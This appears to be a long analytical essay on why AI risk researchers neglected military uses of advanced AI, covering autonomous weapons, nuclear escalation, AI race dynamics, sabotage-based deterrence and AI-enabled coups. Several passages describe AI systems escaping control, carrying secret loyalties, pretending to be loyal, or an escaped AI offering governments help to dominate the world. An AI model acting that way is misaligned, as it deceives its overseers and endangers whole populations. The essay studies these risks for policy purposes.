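Aguirre also argued that autonomous weapons could start a war that escalates to other weapons. Commanders want predictable weapons, but an enemy can exploit a weapon whose behavior it can predict. Designers of weapons that must fight other machines will therefore make them less predictable and faster, until people can no longer intervene to stop a clash from growing.

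He compared the lives at stake. Suppose robots would save S soldiers in a war but raise the chance of a nuclear war by Δp, and a nuclear war would kill N people. The exchange saves lives on average only if

S > Δp × N.

If S is 50,000 and N is one billion, at the low end of Aguirre's range, the robots do more harm than good if they raise the chance of nuclear war by more than 1 in 20,000. This is a strong argument if Δp is positive, but Aguirre did not estimate Δp, and Bogosian had given reasons why it might be negative. If lost machines cause less anger than lost soldiers, robots could save lives both directly and by making nuclear war less likely.

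Maas and colleagues also considered AI's link to nuclear weapons much more dangerous than swarms. A swarm has to do all the killing itself, while an AI system connected to nuclear weapons only has to contribute to one bad decision about an existing arsenal. They outlined six ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely. Bad advice or a false warning could be enough for some of these, without any autonomous weapon, so a ban on killer robots would not prevent them.

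### What the campaigns left out

Christian Ruhl's 2022 *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* for Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes how this affected where money and staff went. The largest campaigns concentrated on humanitarian harm. Few people studied strategic risks, such as faster decisions, commanders who trust a machine too readily, and the effect of autonomy on nuclear stability, and they had even less money. Ruhl did not think a binding ban was the most tractable goal. He advised donors to fund confidence-building measures (steps that make rivals less suspicious of each other) and research on strategic risks, and to begin with the few states most likely to use the weapons.

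Founders Pledge had an incentive to find neglected causes because it looks for them, but its description fits what others observed. According to Maas and colleagues, the debate was mostly about whether the weapons break humanitarian law or offend human dignity, and much less about how many people they could kill. The UN's agenda was also narrow. The General Assembly did not ask for governments' views on military AI "other than lethal autonomous weapons systems" until a December 2024 resolution, which Acheson (2025) quotes in a submission for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

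Even researchers who noticed the wider subject of military AI tended to come back to weapons. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) deals with strategic harm, and assumes for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than ordinary ones. It argues that the time for a full ban seemed to be passing because the major powers had already committed to the technology. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls the effects of AI on military decision-making understudied, but concentrates on weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions.

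In his essay on autonomous weapons, Aguirre set aside cyberweapons as "an important but distinct issue", along with AI that helps people with strategy or identifying targets. That was sensible for an essay on that subject, but it excluded nearly everything Amodei had described to GiveWell in 2015.

Part of the debate does apply to more capable systems. A commenter on Bogosian's post asked what would happen if a president lost an election and refused to leave while an invincible robot army still accepted the president's codes. Human soldiers would probably escort the president out. Bogosian replied that machines able to lead large formations would probably have general intelligence, so people could demand that they also have a "decent moral compass". But Aguirre noted that a weapon able to refuse illegal orders may also refuse legal ones, while one that can't refuse removes an existing barrier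 to atrocities. A state with a superhuman planner would face the same choice with much more at stake, but neither man extended the argument to that case.

If the experts in Geneva finished a strict treaty in 2028 and every country obeyed it, a drone that destroyed a radar truck without anyone's approval would be illegal. An AI planner that outperformed the whole general staff would probably remain legal, provided that an officer approved each attack it proposed. An AI system that designed better missiles or found a way to track submarines probably would too. A rival that feared for its nuclear deterrent would have as much reason to strike first as it had before the treaty. This would be true even if Bogosian was right about everything and autonomous weapons save lives on balance.

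## Did expertise, secrecy and fear of an arms race hold researchers back?

Campaigners against killer drones deliberately chose a narrow subject, but researchers at MIRI and FHI were free to write about an AI planner that obeys a general staff. Their theories and funding only partly explain why they so rarely did. They may also have lacked the right training, known too little about what armed forces were planning, feared giving governments ideas, or worried about sounding like a science fiction film. People gave some of these reasons at the time, and others are later guesses. These explanations can be partly tested. If training was the obstacle, the gap between work on loss of control and work on military uses should have narrowed when political scientists joined the field. If researchers were keeping dangerous ideas quiet, they should have left the most dangerous ones unpublished.

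### The wrong training

In 2015 GiveWell quoted the main organisations' descriptions of their work. MIRI said it did "foundational mathematical research", and FHI said it used "the tools of mathematics, philosophy, and science". Mathematics can help show whether a machine will let people switch it off, but it is less useful for understanding how a frightened government behaves, which scholars study through archives, interviews with officials and war games.

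GiveWell partly recognised this at the time. Its questions for further investigation included whether funders could adapt approaches from international peace and security or from nuclear weapons policy. But Karnofsky came to believe that no mainstream field could count as "the locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, a sociological study, quotes him as saying he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the issues than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI. His view was reasonable for loss of control, which few others had studied, but it did not fit war between nuclear powers, which historians and political scientists had been studying since the 1950s.

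The field then passed its priorities on to newcomers. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. It sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a typical recruit as a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence*, joins the forums and takes a job building language models. Someone who enters this way learns which problems matter from people who entered the same way. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that these researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths.

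*Nature* complained in a 2023 editorial, excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists was dominating the conversation about AI. It added that an arms race in military AI was already under way and might bring "doomsday, perhaps, but not of the sort much discussed".

Researchers trying to measure the field's isolation have looked at a different divide, the one between AI safety and AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that dealt with either subject. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two camps. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers.

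These three percentages fit together exactly if Roytburg and Miller left out every link to an author who publishes on both subjects. Such authors make up 51 per cent of those with at least two papers, so the camps are probably less separate than the headline figure suggests. None of the twelve conferences is in security studies, so the study can't show how separate AI safety researchers were from scholars of war, although the choice of conferences suggests that nobody expected to find many scholars of war there.

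Security scholars had the right training, but they did not supply the missing research on military uses of superhuman AI either. RAND Europe's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2025) says that debate about military AI too often favours autonomous weapons or artificial general intelligence (AGI) over other topics, and tactics over strategy. According to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), both AI safety researchers and specialists in military AI ethics underestimated AI agents that armed forces could use for cyberattacks. The paper describes the safety researchers' accounts of loss of control as mostly vague and argued from first principles.

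One obstacle was the habit of sorting AI problems into near-term and long-term ones. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh call this divide a mistake because the connections between the two perspectives deserve more attention. A superhuman planner is a long-term technology, but the governments, submarines and alliances it would affect already exist. Defence ministry analysts who study them have to give advice that is useful for next year's budget, while people who study superintelligence may never have met a senior military officer.

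Lack of training did not completely prevent AI risk researchers from studying military uses. Shulman and Armstrong described in 2011 how a leader in AI might disarm its nuclear rivals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, discusses the military AI arms race separately. Foresight Institute's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) reports on a workshop about coordination between great powers, whose participants included staff from FHI, MIRI, CSER and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Security specialists were also willing to address the subject when asked. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), authors with backgrounds in AI, international relations and national security debate whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance.

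The timing still favours this explanation. Dafoe, a political scientist, gave the military problem its fullest early recognition within a few years of joining the field, and his training probably had something to do with it.

### Could outsiders have seen anything?

Armed forces keep their plans secret, so a researcher without a security clearance might reasonably choose another subject. GiveWell didn't mention secrecy in its overview or record why Amodei expected the military problem to be so hard to address.

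*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the most systematic attempt to find military connections among AGI projects. Baum tried to identify every active project to build AGI and recorded seven things about each, including whether it had military connections. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published the survey, he searched scholarly papers, project websites and press articles, including eleven technical surveys and eight years of the field's main journal. He found 45 projects, few of them with known military connections. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 projects, again few with known military connections.

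The second survey found many projects that the first had missed, and Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that their total was a lower bound. They also warned that a project's real character might differ from what it published. Most companies, for example, did not list profit among their goals.

Finding nothing in open sources can be weak evidence that no secret project exists. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that some army has a secret AGI project, and a 10 per cent chance that open sources would reveal such a project. After finding nothing, the researcher should lower the estimate only to about 18 per cent (0.18 ÷ 0.98). If open sources had a 90 per cent chance of revealing the project, the estimate should fall to about 2 per cent. Baum's result is better evidence about companies and universities, which like to advertise their work, than about defence laboratories.

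But much about military AI was public. Maas and colleagues describe the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year, $1 billion American programme of the 1980s that aimed at full machine intelligence. They also describe a logistics planning tool from the first Gulf War that allegedly repaid thirty years of the Pentagon's investment in AI. In February 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US Congress and president, presented its conclusions in an open meeting. *Imaginaries of omniscience* quotes its conclusion that AI "will transform all aspects of military affairs" and describes such statements as more faith-based than demonstrable. The commission also warned that AI would shorten the time for decisions from minutes to seconds. Documents like these contain more ambitions than plans, but a researcher who wanted to think about deterrence could have started from them.

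Secrecy is a weaker explanation. Researchers couldn't observe a superintelligence escaping its makers, yet they wrote books about it. They reasoned from simple assumptions about goals and incentives, and they could have done the same for two rival governments. Nuclear strategists had worked this way for decades without knowing the other side's war plans.

Secrecy can also make outside analysis more valuable. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) describes the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Officials kept information about Soviet forces secret for years and sidelined doubters in the army and navy. The resulting rush hastened the arrival of intercontinental missiles, which better assessments might have delayed. These missiles leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

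### Ideas that might start a race

A researcher who saw the danger might still have decided to say nothing. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) supplied terms for describing this choice, including "information hazard" for the danger in spreading true information. A bomb blueprint is an obvious example, but a general idea can also be dangerous, because a physicist who hears that fission can power a bomb may be able to work out the rest.

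Bostrom also described an attention hazard, in which people add to a danger by drawing attention to information that is already published. An adversary has to search through many ways to do harm to find a good one, and respected experts shorten that search if they hold a conference on a particular weakness. A report on how AI might expose missile submarines could likewise draw a defence ministry's attention to the idea, even if every fact in it was already public.

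The decision to publish can be written as a simple comparison. Let q be the chance that governments would think of the idea anyway, B the benefit of helping them prepare for its dangers, and H the harm if publication is what gives them the idea. Publishing does more good than harm on average when

qB > (1 − q)H.

If the harm is four times the benefit, q has to be above 80 per cent. A careful person might have stayed quiet in 2010, when it was easy to believe that few generals had heard of an intelligence explosion. The case for staying quiet became much weaker once governments were publicly discussing the military importance of AI.

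In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) raised a related worry about language, distinguishing the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. Developers who believe they are in a race may cut corners on safety and governance, and governments may become more likely to fight. They asked what the research community could do about this, and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. They published this warning openly, so they clearly did not think researchers should avoid the subject altogether.

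It is unclear how much of this kept people quiet. Karnofsky worried about premature regulation, and Bostrom thought small groups have the most influence before states notice the subject, so both saw drawbacks to government attention. But neither view amounts to an admission that anyone held back a paper about war, and people who hold back papers rarely say so.

The published record also counts against the idea that researchers deliberately kept quiet. Shulman and Armstrong had published perhaps the most dangerous idea, the disarming of nuclear rivals, and Bostrom discussed pre-emptive strikes in a bestseller. Researchers who thought such ideas too hazardous to print would presumably have left these out first. Bostrom believed that studying existential risks would, on balance, tend to reduce them, and he warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire because people are drawn to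 secrets.

Even writing that covered only loss of control introduced governments to the idea of dominance through AI, because the usual argument starts with a machine that could give its owner control of the world. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the ideas of "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage" became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release in 2022. Officials concluded that the United States had to gain that advantage before China did.

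Companies had been making the case for a race long before that. In 2017, according to the same article, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The article's author and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked together on the underlying research, think the idea of a race to AGI is based on a misreading of China, whose main national plan for spreading AI through the economy doesn't mention AGI. The article continues Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier argument, so it isn't an independent check on it. But other British experts share the worry, and warn in essays described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* that the image of an arms race can be self-fulfilling, whether or not it is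 accurate.

These concerns are a good reason to write carefully about the subject, but a weaker reason to avoid it, because people with something to sell kept talking about it. The people missing from the missile gap debate had better figures and less alarming conclusions.

### Killer robots in the newspapers

Researchers repeatedly said at the time that they disliked the public image of their subject. FLI listed "robots are the main concern" as a myth about AI and answered that misaligned intelligence "needs no body, only an internet connection". It also made fun of news stories illustrated with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. GiveWell agreed with Stuart Russell that many critics argued against the idea of conscious machines driven by negative emotions and ignored the worry about badly specified goals. In 2023, Maas and colleagues still thought that popular culture had fed misperceptions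 of the field's concerns.

A new field with a reputation to build had reason to stress the difference. Bostrom called the general problem a signalling hazard, in which a topic attracts so many crackpots that serious academics avoid it for fear of looking like one. Other academics protect themselves with "hypertrophic formalism", using far more mathematics than the problem needs because crackpots find it hard to imitate. He did not mention AI in that passage, but the pressure he described would have favoured mathematical work on AI goals over scenarios about military use.

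This probably affected how people explained loss of control more than what they studied. FLI objected to pictures of armed robots, but it also made *Slaughterbots*, the best-known film about them. Nuclear deterrence was also a respectable academic subject, so in 2014 a paper on AI and missile submarines would have sounded much more sober than one about a machine that turns the planet into paperclips.

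### Military exclusions in official texts

Starting in 2023, governments wrote rules and set up institutions for AI. Several of the main civilian texts leave out military use, either explicitly or by not discussing it.

| Text | Treatment of military use |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit (November 2023) | Mentions "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control", but not armed forces |
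| UN General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (March 2024) | Covers AI systems "in the non-military domain" |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" |
| First full International AI Safety Report (January 2025) | Has a section on loss of control and none on military use |

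These texts came too late to explain what GiveWell noticed in 2015, and their drafters had their own reasons for excluding defence. The EU's founding treaty makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The preamble to the AI Act also describes public international law as the more suitable framework for AI used with lethal force. Governments have long kept defence out of civilian regulation, and they would probably have done so here even if nobody had written about superintelligence.

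The exclusions do help keep the imbalance in place. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. It lists four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company that signs must therefore study whether its model might escape human control, but nothing on the list requires it to study what a defence ministry might do with a model that stays under control.

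The national institutes that test advanced models are a more mixed case, because they work with defence officials. The American institute set up a task force with the Pentagon and other agencies in November 2024 to test models for national security risks. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and announced that the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. But the institutes mainly test what criminals, terrorists or hostile states could do with a model, or what the model might do by itself. A government is unlikely to ask its own testers whether its use of an obedient model would frighten a rival into attacking.

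Diplomats discuss military AI in other forums. Besides the UN weapons talks, there are summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in February 2023. The first was in The Hague, followed by Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. At the Hague summit, the United States launched a separate political declaration on the subject. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that some thirty governments had joined that declaration.

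The military summits cover much more than killer robots. The Seoul document, for example, calls for human control over actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. China endorsed The Hague statement but not the Seoul document. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed the final text, and that neither the United States nor China did. In *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia (2025) identifies the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications as the most serious long-term risk. She is a member of the global commission on responsible military AI that grew out of these summits.

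Neither the civilian testers nor the military diplomats are responsible for working out how other countries would react to a government that owned a superhuman planner. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, may have to discuss civilian and military AI together. Their officials returned to talks on AI in May 2026, according to *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026). The paper points out that AI's capabilities are hard to measure and increasingly tied to both economic competition and military power, which will make it difficult for the negotiators to agree on where civilian AI ends.

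## What did later research find about states with superhuman AI?

Since late 2024, researchers have looked much more closely at what governments might do to each other in a race for superhuman AI, and at what a government might do with a superhuman AI that obeyed it. The subject is still new. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that scholars of international relations now write about AI and war, but overwhelmingly about narrow AI.

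Researchers who wrote little about military uses in 2015 could have made some of the newer arguments, which require only an understanding of how governments behave when they are afraid. The other arguments depend on facts about recent AI systems that were not available then.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) asked whether the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does. They borrowed two assumptions from people who favour a race, such as Aschenbrenner, and worked out what else would follow from them. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which requires a very fast jump in AI ability and some way to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival.

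If both assumptions hold, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and it would have to act before the project succeeded. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and gamble that the United States would not answer with an all-out nuclear strike. Katzke and Futerman saw only three ways to avoid this danger:

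- China does not realise what is at stake. But then there is no rival to race against.
- The United States hides the project. But a project of this size uses too much electricity, equipment and staff to stay secret.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and neither side can spare time for safety.

A project that avoided war would still have to avoid losing control of its own system. To keep rivals from catching up, it would have to improve the system very quickly, which would leave little time to adapt its safety methods. If the developers lost control, they would have released a system that, by assumption, can defeat any army. Even if they kept control, the few people who command the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country has over its rivals.

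Katzke and Futerman called this situation a trust dilemma. Each government would rather both held back than win a race, but would rather race than hold back alone. They gave each side 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints the last two numbers in an unusual order, but only this reading fits their description.) If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back earns 10p points on average and racing earns 2p + (1 − p). A government should therefore hold back whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman thought inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

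Their second assumption creates a problem for this argument. A government that cares most about survival will consider falling under a rival's power a catastrophe, not a slightly worse result than a race. The answer then depends on the gap between the two bad outcomes, as these invented values show:

| Value if both race | Value if only the rival races | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
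|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11% |
| 1 | −100 | 93% |
| −90 | −100 | 56% |

The bottom row would represent Katzke and Futerman's reply. They argued that racing could be nearly as bad as losing, because a race may end in war, loss of control or tyranny. To hold back, a government that believes this needs only slightly better than even odds that its rival will do the same. A government that thinks it can race safely needs near certainty, which few inspection systems could provide.

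Katzke and Futerman were optimistic about inspections partly because of research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argued that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses of a technology and when the technology is not used in much else that a country does. Katzke and Futerman thought that a superintelligence project, with its enormous data centres, would meet both conditions. Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful about AI in general. In the volume on general AI from Perry World House and RAND, they put it in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military forms are closely connected and often identical. They proposed a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware. The two views are compatible as long as superintelligence needs unusually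 large data centres. In a note, Katzke and Futerman accepted that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could remove that need.

### Could AI cancel a nuclear deterrent?

*The Manhattan Trap* assumes that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. In the Perry World House volume, the political scientist James Fearon argues that general AI would allow neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. An attacker would have to get an extremely complex operation right the first time, without a realistic test. The defender could add decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect command computers from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads.

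Some arithmetic supports Fearon. If a country has 200 separate missile launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per launcher, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives. But this calculation assumes that the attacker's success against one launcher doesn't affect its chance against the others. An AI that broke into the command network might disable all of them at once, so the attacker's chance of success depends heavily on how well that network is isolated.

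Rendall and colleagues were not fully reassured. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of, and they replied that a threat that is hard to imagine need not be improbable. They said that AI is harder to count than missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead. A government might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems, and both might then expect to win.

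Even if Fearon is right about the technology, governments could still act as if he were wrong. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same volume, and *Against Racing to AGI* both raise Maas and colleagues' concern that even a false belief about a rival's AI can be dangerous.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to explain why fear of disaster might not restrain an AI race as it restrains nuclear war. A government considering a nuclear first strike is undecided when the prize is worth

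V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it fails, and I is the cost of trying. With I at 1 and D at 100, a strike that works nine times in ten is tempting if the prize is worth more than about 12. A strike that works one time in ten is tempting only above 910. The enemy's surviving weapons therefore protect both sides. In the paper's version of an AI race, the loser has no second strike, because the winner dominates it in every domain. Waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely either, because the other side carries on.

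This result depends on the winner dominating completely. If Fearon is right, the loser still has nuclear weapons after the winner finishes its AI, so the winner must worry about D.

Researchers also disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the volume, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that fast races make people cut corners and keep secrets. Kreps's argument depends on the race being both fast and open, but governments that fear sabotage or theft have good reason to avoid openness.

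### Peace through sabotage

In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They asked how states could avoid a war over AI before they trusted each other enough to sign a treaty. They proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving its owner control of the world.

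*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the argument and answered its critics. It described the most plausible route to dominance as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Rivals would fear that this might work, or that its owner might lose control. They would also be able to interfere, because leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily, and many have fragile supply chains and poor security. Hendrycks and Khoja proposed that governments agree on a set of escalating responses, say which kinds of research they will not tolerate, and gradually add inspections.

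Under MAIM, a state would strike before a rival's AI project was complete, whereas nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack. The state would not need to prove who had attacked whom, because it would be responding to the project itself.

The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, they argued that giving up an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. A government that races therefore ends up no worse off if it is caught than if it had obeyed, and it wins if it is not caught. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that threats can be useful even when they do not stop a project. They can push it towards safer methods, make it spend money on protection, and show everyone else how determined it is. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage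 as a way to gain time, but Hendrycks and Khoja concede much of the RAND researchers' criticism about deterrence.

RAND's later essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects more bluntly that the basic threat "just isn't credible" because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments could do it with hacking, supply-chain attacks and conventional weapons. The disagreement is partly about how much damage is enough, since delaying a project by three months is much easier than ending it.

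Timing may be the bigger problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments will struggle to observe a rival's progress reliably. If spies need two months to notice a recursion and saboteurs need another month to stop it, the threat works against a six-month recursion but not a two-week one. David Abecassis of MIRI warned that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections range from months to years, and that governments could forbid some earlier step if these proved wrong. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so both sides rely on forecasts.

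In MIRI's 2025 agenda, Barnett and Scher noted that AI projects would need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing their systems, but not so much that rival governments couldn't watch and sabotage them. They called thinking about sabotage "nascent" and included it among roughly 400 research questions.

Barnett and Scher mainly asked how the world could halt AI development when most governments do not yet want to. They suggested first building an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools that would make a halt possible. They accepted some risk that an authoritarian government might take over such a powerful system, but argued that careful design and enforcement by many countries could reduce it. They still rated the danger of lasting bad rule under a halt as medium.

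Frelinger and Mueller (2026), both of RAND, later suggested almost the opposite of MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* proposed making American AI more resilient, so that the country could deter a conflict without an all-out race. The proposal was inspired by measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, warn that protecting AI projects against sabotage may look like a serious escalation.

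Both sides have a point, because a protected data centre could serve two purposes. Hidden submarines stabilised the Cold War by letting a country retaliate without letting it disarm its enemy. A data centre that survives an attack may keep hospitals and banks running, but it may also be used to finish the superintelligence that the attacker was trying to stop. A rival would need to know which purpose the protection served.

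### An army that always obeys

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) focuses on a state's own leaders rather than its rivals. It examines whether a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. If AI systems and robots loyal to one leader do this work, people can no longer limit the leader's power by refusing.

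The report describes how this could happen without anyone planning a coup at the start. During a crisis with a rival country, an army buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and nobody wants to delay. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but do not decide which takes priority. The conflict appears only when the head of state gives an illegal order.

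A coup leader might not need the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because other forces did not intervene. The leader of an AI project could also make its systems secretly loyal and have each generation pass that loyalty to the next, until some controlled weapons. Or a few people might keep the best systems for themselves. Forethought estimated that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, a single project could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030. Since these would work about five times as many hours as people, they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

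Forethought agrees with the objection that armed forces are cautious and will examine such systems closely, but thinks that competition could rush the decision to use them, and that a company far ahead of its inspectors could hide a loyalty in its systems. Another objection is that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup could remove the safeguards first. Forethought replies that one person cannot easily remove all of them, and that some leaders would never attempt a coup without a clear opportunity. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one supplier's systems would affect only part of the army and the rest could still resist. It also recommends that governments prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to take over.

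### A list with war at the top

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, comes closest to answering GiveWell's question about importance. Martin asked which catastrophes people could cause with AI that did not seize power itself. He started from the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, and had access to all the descriptions respondents wrote of their "other scenarios".

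Martin rated war as high in severity and moderately plausible. He rated social decay as highly plausible but low to moderate in severity, and global totalitarianism as moderate to high in severity but not very plausible. He concluded that war was the biggest threat overall, because it has devastated countries before and because specific AI technologies could plausibly make it more likely. In one of his scenarios, a fault in Russia's AI monitoring system sets off a false alarm during an exercise, and NATO strikes first.

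Martin said his scores were rough first impressions, meant to show where more research was needed, and small changes would alter the order. If he had rated the plausibility of war as low, war would have scored 3 and fallen below decay. He gave totalitarianism a low score partly because totalitarian states are rare and he had not seen good evidence that AI would favour them. Forethought's argument about obedient armies might have changed his mind.

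The ranking also excludes a hostile AI takeover. Martin assumed that AI would improve over years and be aligned well enough that misuse remained the main worry. His result supports giving war more attention than other kinds of misuse, but it can't show that war matters as much as loss of control.

Martin's list of eight military technologies is also relevant to a question that Shulman and Armstrong had left open in 2011. He considered AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons the nearest dangers. He thought drones, automated command and faster weapons research would take longer to have a catastrophic effect, because armed forces have to develop and buy equipment. He put advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and orbital weapons last. If he is right, a state with superhuman AI might be able to attack computers long before it could disarm a nuclear rival.

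### How each danger feeds the other

Most of this research distinguishes military use from loss of control but also finds many connections between them. The best known is the race to develop AI, which *Racing to the Precipice* described in 2013. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

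A failure of control could also do far more harm in a military system than in an office assistant. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives the example of an AI assigned to maintain deterrence, which might treat an unclear signal as a threat and escalate faster than people could follow.

Fear of losing control could in turn start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a country's allies to worry if it begins an intelligence recursion, because they would suffer too if the recursion went wrong. A rival would then have a reason to attack whether it expected the recursion to succeed or fail. Rendall and colleagues also mention the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaped AI could send its code and engineering instructions to governments with little to lose and offer to help them dominate the world.

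Reducing one danger does not always reduce the other. Better alignment makes an AI planner less likely to escape, but it also makes a dictator's army more reliable. Forethought argues that coups are a danger whether or not the AI is aligned, because people might use an AI that only pretends to be loyal and might later take power from them. Rendall and colleagues argue that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war to prevent it, but are also unlikely to take precautions against losing control. Warning them about loss of control could therefore make war more likely. In a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre of RAND similarly said that progress on one of general AI's security problems could make another worse.

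These connections weaken the old argument for studying control first and war later. To estimate how likely people are to lose control of AI, a researcher has to judge how much risk frightened governments will accept, which is partly a question about war.

### What someone could have worked out in 2015

| Finding | What was available by 2015 | Later evidence it needed |
|---|---|---|
| A project that promises dominance gives rivals a reason to attack early | Cold War theory and Bostrom's book | None |
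| A false belief about a rival's AI can start a war | The history of the missile gap | None |
| The fast progress needed for dominance also makes control harder | Bostrom's book | None |
| Obedient AI lets a leader rule without human support | Shulman's 2008 argument about obedient brain emulations | None for the main argument, but experiments showed that AI can hide a loyalty |
| Governments could watch and sabotage a rival's project | Only a general argument that this depends on how people build AI | The need for huge data centres and scarce chips |
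| AI advisers might escalate a crisis, or an enemy might manipulate them | A plausible guess | Tests of language models |
| Cyberattacks are among the nearest dangers | A plausible guess | AI systems that write good computer code |

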